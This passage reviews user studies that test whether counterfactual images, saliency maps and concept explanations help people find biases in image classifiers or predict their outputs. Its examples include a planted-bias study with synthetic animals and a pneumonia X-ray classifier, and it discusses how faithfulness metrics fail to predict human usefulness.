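Methods that discover concepts automatically are meant to fill this gap, but Penzel and Denzler got only hints from them. They applied two such methods to the dark-cats classifier. The most important concept they found for "cat" was described as "vehicles". The words closest to the second most important concept included "black", "armor" and "equipment". Someone who already knew about the fur colour could see it in these words, but it would be hard to discover from them.

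Candidates can also come from a description of the image. In DeX, a program by Baia and Cavallaro, a language model extracts tags from this description. When Baia and Cavallaro grouped the resulting explanations by topic, they found that "private" mostly meant nudity and intimate moments in one collection of photographs, while in another it also covered documents, cars and personal belongings such as phones. But the language model sometimes left "people" out of the tags for a picture full of people. Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people alone can be enough for the label "private", so DeX could miss an important cause.

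A counterfactual search can expose a property that nobody listed in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example in which the search was supposed to change a face from "not smiling" to "smiling". The search left the mouth as it was and made a watermark more opaque, which suggested that the classifier relied on the watermark. Only a user study can show how often people notice such a change and draw the right conclusion.

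### Can people find a planted bias?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran the most careful test of this. They invented two animals made of eight blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' colour and block shape also correlated with the class, but background and posture did not. Because the researchers drew the images, they could measure each attribute's true effect on the classifier.

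They recruited 240 people online and kept 192 after excluding those who gave careless or confused answers. Each participant judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactual images, which showed an animal changing as the classifier's score rose or fell. A second group saw image regions that belonged to automatically discovered concepts. The third got no explanation, only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score. The table gives the share of correct answers.

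| What people saw | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Block shape | Posture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Sorted image grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual images did not significantly outperform the grid, but they did help people find the colour bias. This bias was hard to spot in the grid because colour mattered mainly for animals whose leg position was ambiguous. People tended to miss the bias if they reasoned that a relevant colour should perfectly separate the two animals.

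Participants who were shown the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. As with pixel maps, they couldn't tell from it whether colour, shape or posture mattered. The study had no group with saliency maps, so it does not show how well participants would have done with them.

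The counterfactual images misled some people about the background. Its colour shifted faintly as the animal changed, by 0.045 compared with 0.662 for the legs on the same scale. Of the 21 participants who reported noticing the shift, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Changing the background alone flipped 2.6% of the classifier's labels, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. Sixt and colleagues treat the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, but the participants' conclusion was reasonable if they took "relevant" to mean "able to change the label".

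### Can people predict the classifier's output?

*GANterfactual* compares counterfactual images with pixel maps on a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Few of the 118 participants had experience in health care. Each participant saw counterfactual images from a GAN, superpixels from LIME, or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network to the pixels. They then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 12 X-rays "pneumonia". The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications from each class, so a participant could not do well just by diagnosing the patient.

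People shown counterfactual images predicted the classifier's output better than people shown LIME explanations, by 1.55 standard deviations, and better than people shown LRP explanations, by 1.47. Both differences are very large for a study of this kind.

However, these images nearly reveal the classifier's label. The generator clouds the lungs if the classifier labeled them healthy and clears them if it labeled them diseased. A participant who understood this could infer the label from the direction of the change, without knowing anything about how the classifier would treat another X-ray. The heatmaps gave no such clue, since they highlighted much the same regions in cloudy and clear lungs.

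Better evidence comes from a final question that asked participants to describe in their own words what the classifier looked for. Those who had seen counterfactual images more often mentioned cloudiness, which distinguished the two classes in the training data. The advantage was smaller, at 0.66 standard deviations over LIME and 0.85 over LRP. People who had seen pixel maps tended to name places, such as the abdomen or the spine. The paper cautions that the result may depend on the task, because pneumonia shows up as a change in texture. Counterfactual images might help less in tasks that depend on an object's location.

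*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the giveaway by withholding explanations during the test. Its 465 participants first studied images together with explanations and the classifier's predictions, then predicted the classifier's output on new images. The three tasks were to tell huskies from wolves, otters from beavers, and kit foxes from red foxes.

VisionLogic explains a prediction with a few of the network's internal features. To find the concept a feature responds to, it blurs parts of the image until the feature switches off, then highlights the region whose blurring caused this. Its concepts therefore come from intervening on pixels. Geng and colleagues compared them with concepts from ACE and CRAFT, two older concept-discovery methods. People using VisionLogic predicted more accurately in all three tasks, and significantly so in the first two.

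The older methods had given users little benefit. Geng and colleagues divide each group's average accuracy by that of a baseline group, so a score of 1 means no benefit. ACE scored 1.01 on huskies and wolves and 0.96 on otters and beavers. The baseline group itself improved with practice, from 65.7% to 70.3% on huskies and wolves over three sessions. The study did not include counterfactual images, so it remains unknown whether tested regions or redrawn images teach people more.

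Studies of this kind have to separate predicting the classifier's output from recognising the object. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, counts a prediction as correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when the classifier is wrong. In pilot tests for the X-ray study, people often attributed their own reasoning to the classifier, so the researchers had participants give their own diagnosis before predicting the classifier's.

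### Recognisable is not the same as informative

Many user studies set an easier task than predicting what the classifier will do. In the StylEx study, participants watched two animations of the same style coordinate changing, then picked which of two further animations showed that coordinate. A correct answer shows only that the edit has a recognisable effect.

People's scores in *Explaining in Style* do not always match how often the edits flipped the label:

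| Classifier | StylEx: people correct | StylEx: labels flipped | Earlier search: people correct | Earlier search: labels flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived gender | 96% | 83.2% | 78% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 93.9% | 85% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 92% | 91.2% | 91% | 14.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 25.0% | 65% | 1.0% |

On leaf images, people recognised the edits from the two methods almost equally well, although one method's edits flipped six times as many of the classifier's labels. An edit can therefore be clear to people and have almost nothing to do with the classifier. In a second part of the study, other people described each change in up to four words. For all but one of StylEx's coordinates, every description shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier.

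Several newer studies also measure whether explanations are easy to read. For *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched highlighted concepts to examples and described them in one or two words. For *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged how interpretable concepts were, with or without a map of the relevant pixels. In *DEXTER* (2025), participants compared generated images with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and DEXTER's images matched better than an older method's, though this result depends on how reliable the heatmaps are.

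Ratings of trust are even weaker evidence. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The study did not test whether they had understood the decision. In the X-ray study, which did test understanding, LIME users trusted the classifier about as much as those with counterfactual images but predicted its output far less well. Sixt and colleagues stopped asking whether a classifier was fit for use after people in pilot tests approved classifiers they knew to be biased.

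### Where people and automated measures disagree

Automated tests of faithfulness, such as the deletion test, are supposed to identify saliency maps that reflect what the classifier does. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people used different maps to work out a classifier's behaviour. None of the faithfulness measures predicted which maps would help them, so a map can accurately show where the classifier looks without helping its user understand why. The map's visual complexity and the difficulty of telling what mattered in the highlighted area were better predictors of failure.

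Researchers usually prefer the counterfactual that changes the original least, but people may not. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 online workers to choose between counterfactuals, and their choices agreed with a measure of closeness to the original in 63.81% of cases. The study was small and did not use images. Its participants were also thinking about the effort of making a change in their own lives, which doesn't arise when someone inspects an X-ray.

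In the X-ray study, the researchers made larger changes for a different reason: they thought novices would miss subtle ones. They had the generator aim for images that the classifier would assign to the other class with complete confidence, which exaggerated the clouding. They expect that doctors might find the same images overdone. The subtle version would score better on a measure of closeness to the original image, whether the users were novices or doctors.

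Small changes can also mislead people more than a pixel measure suggests. The faint shift in background colour in the study by Sixt and colleagues would barely affect the average pixel difference, but it gave some people a false belief about the classifier. They might have learned more from an edit that changed the legs much more but left the background unchanged, even if it scored worse on closeness.

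Some researchers now replace human judges with models. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, for example, uses vision-language models to rate its counterfactual images. This is far cheaper than the roughly £5,000 that Sixt and colleagues spent on their studies, pilots and software. But a rating of image quality, whether from a model or a person, does not measure whether people can use the image to find a classifier's bias. There is often not even basic evidence that these methods help doctors, who would use many of them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for checking a classifier.
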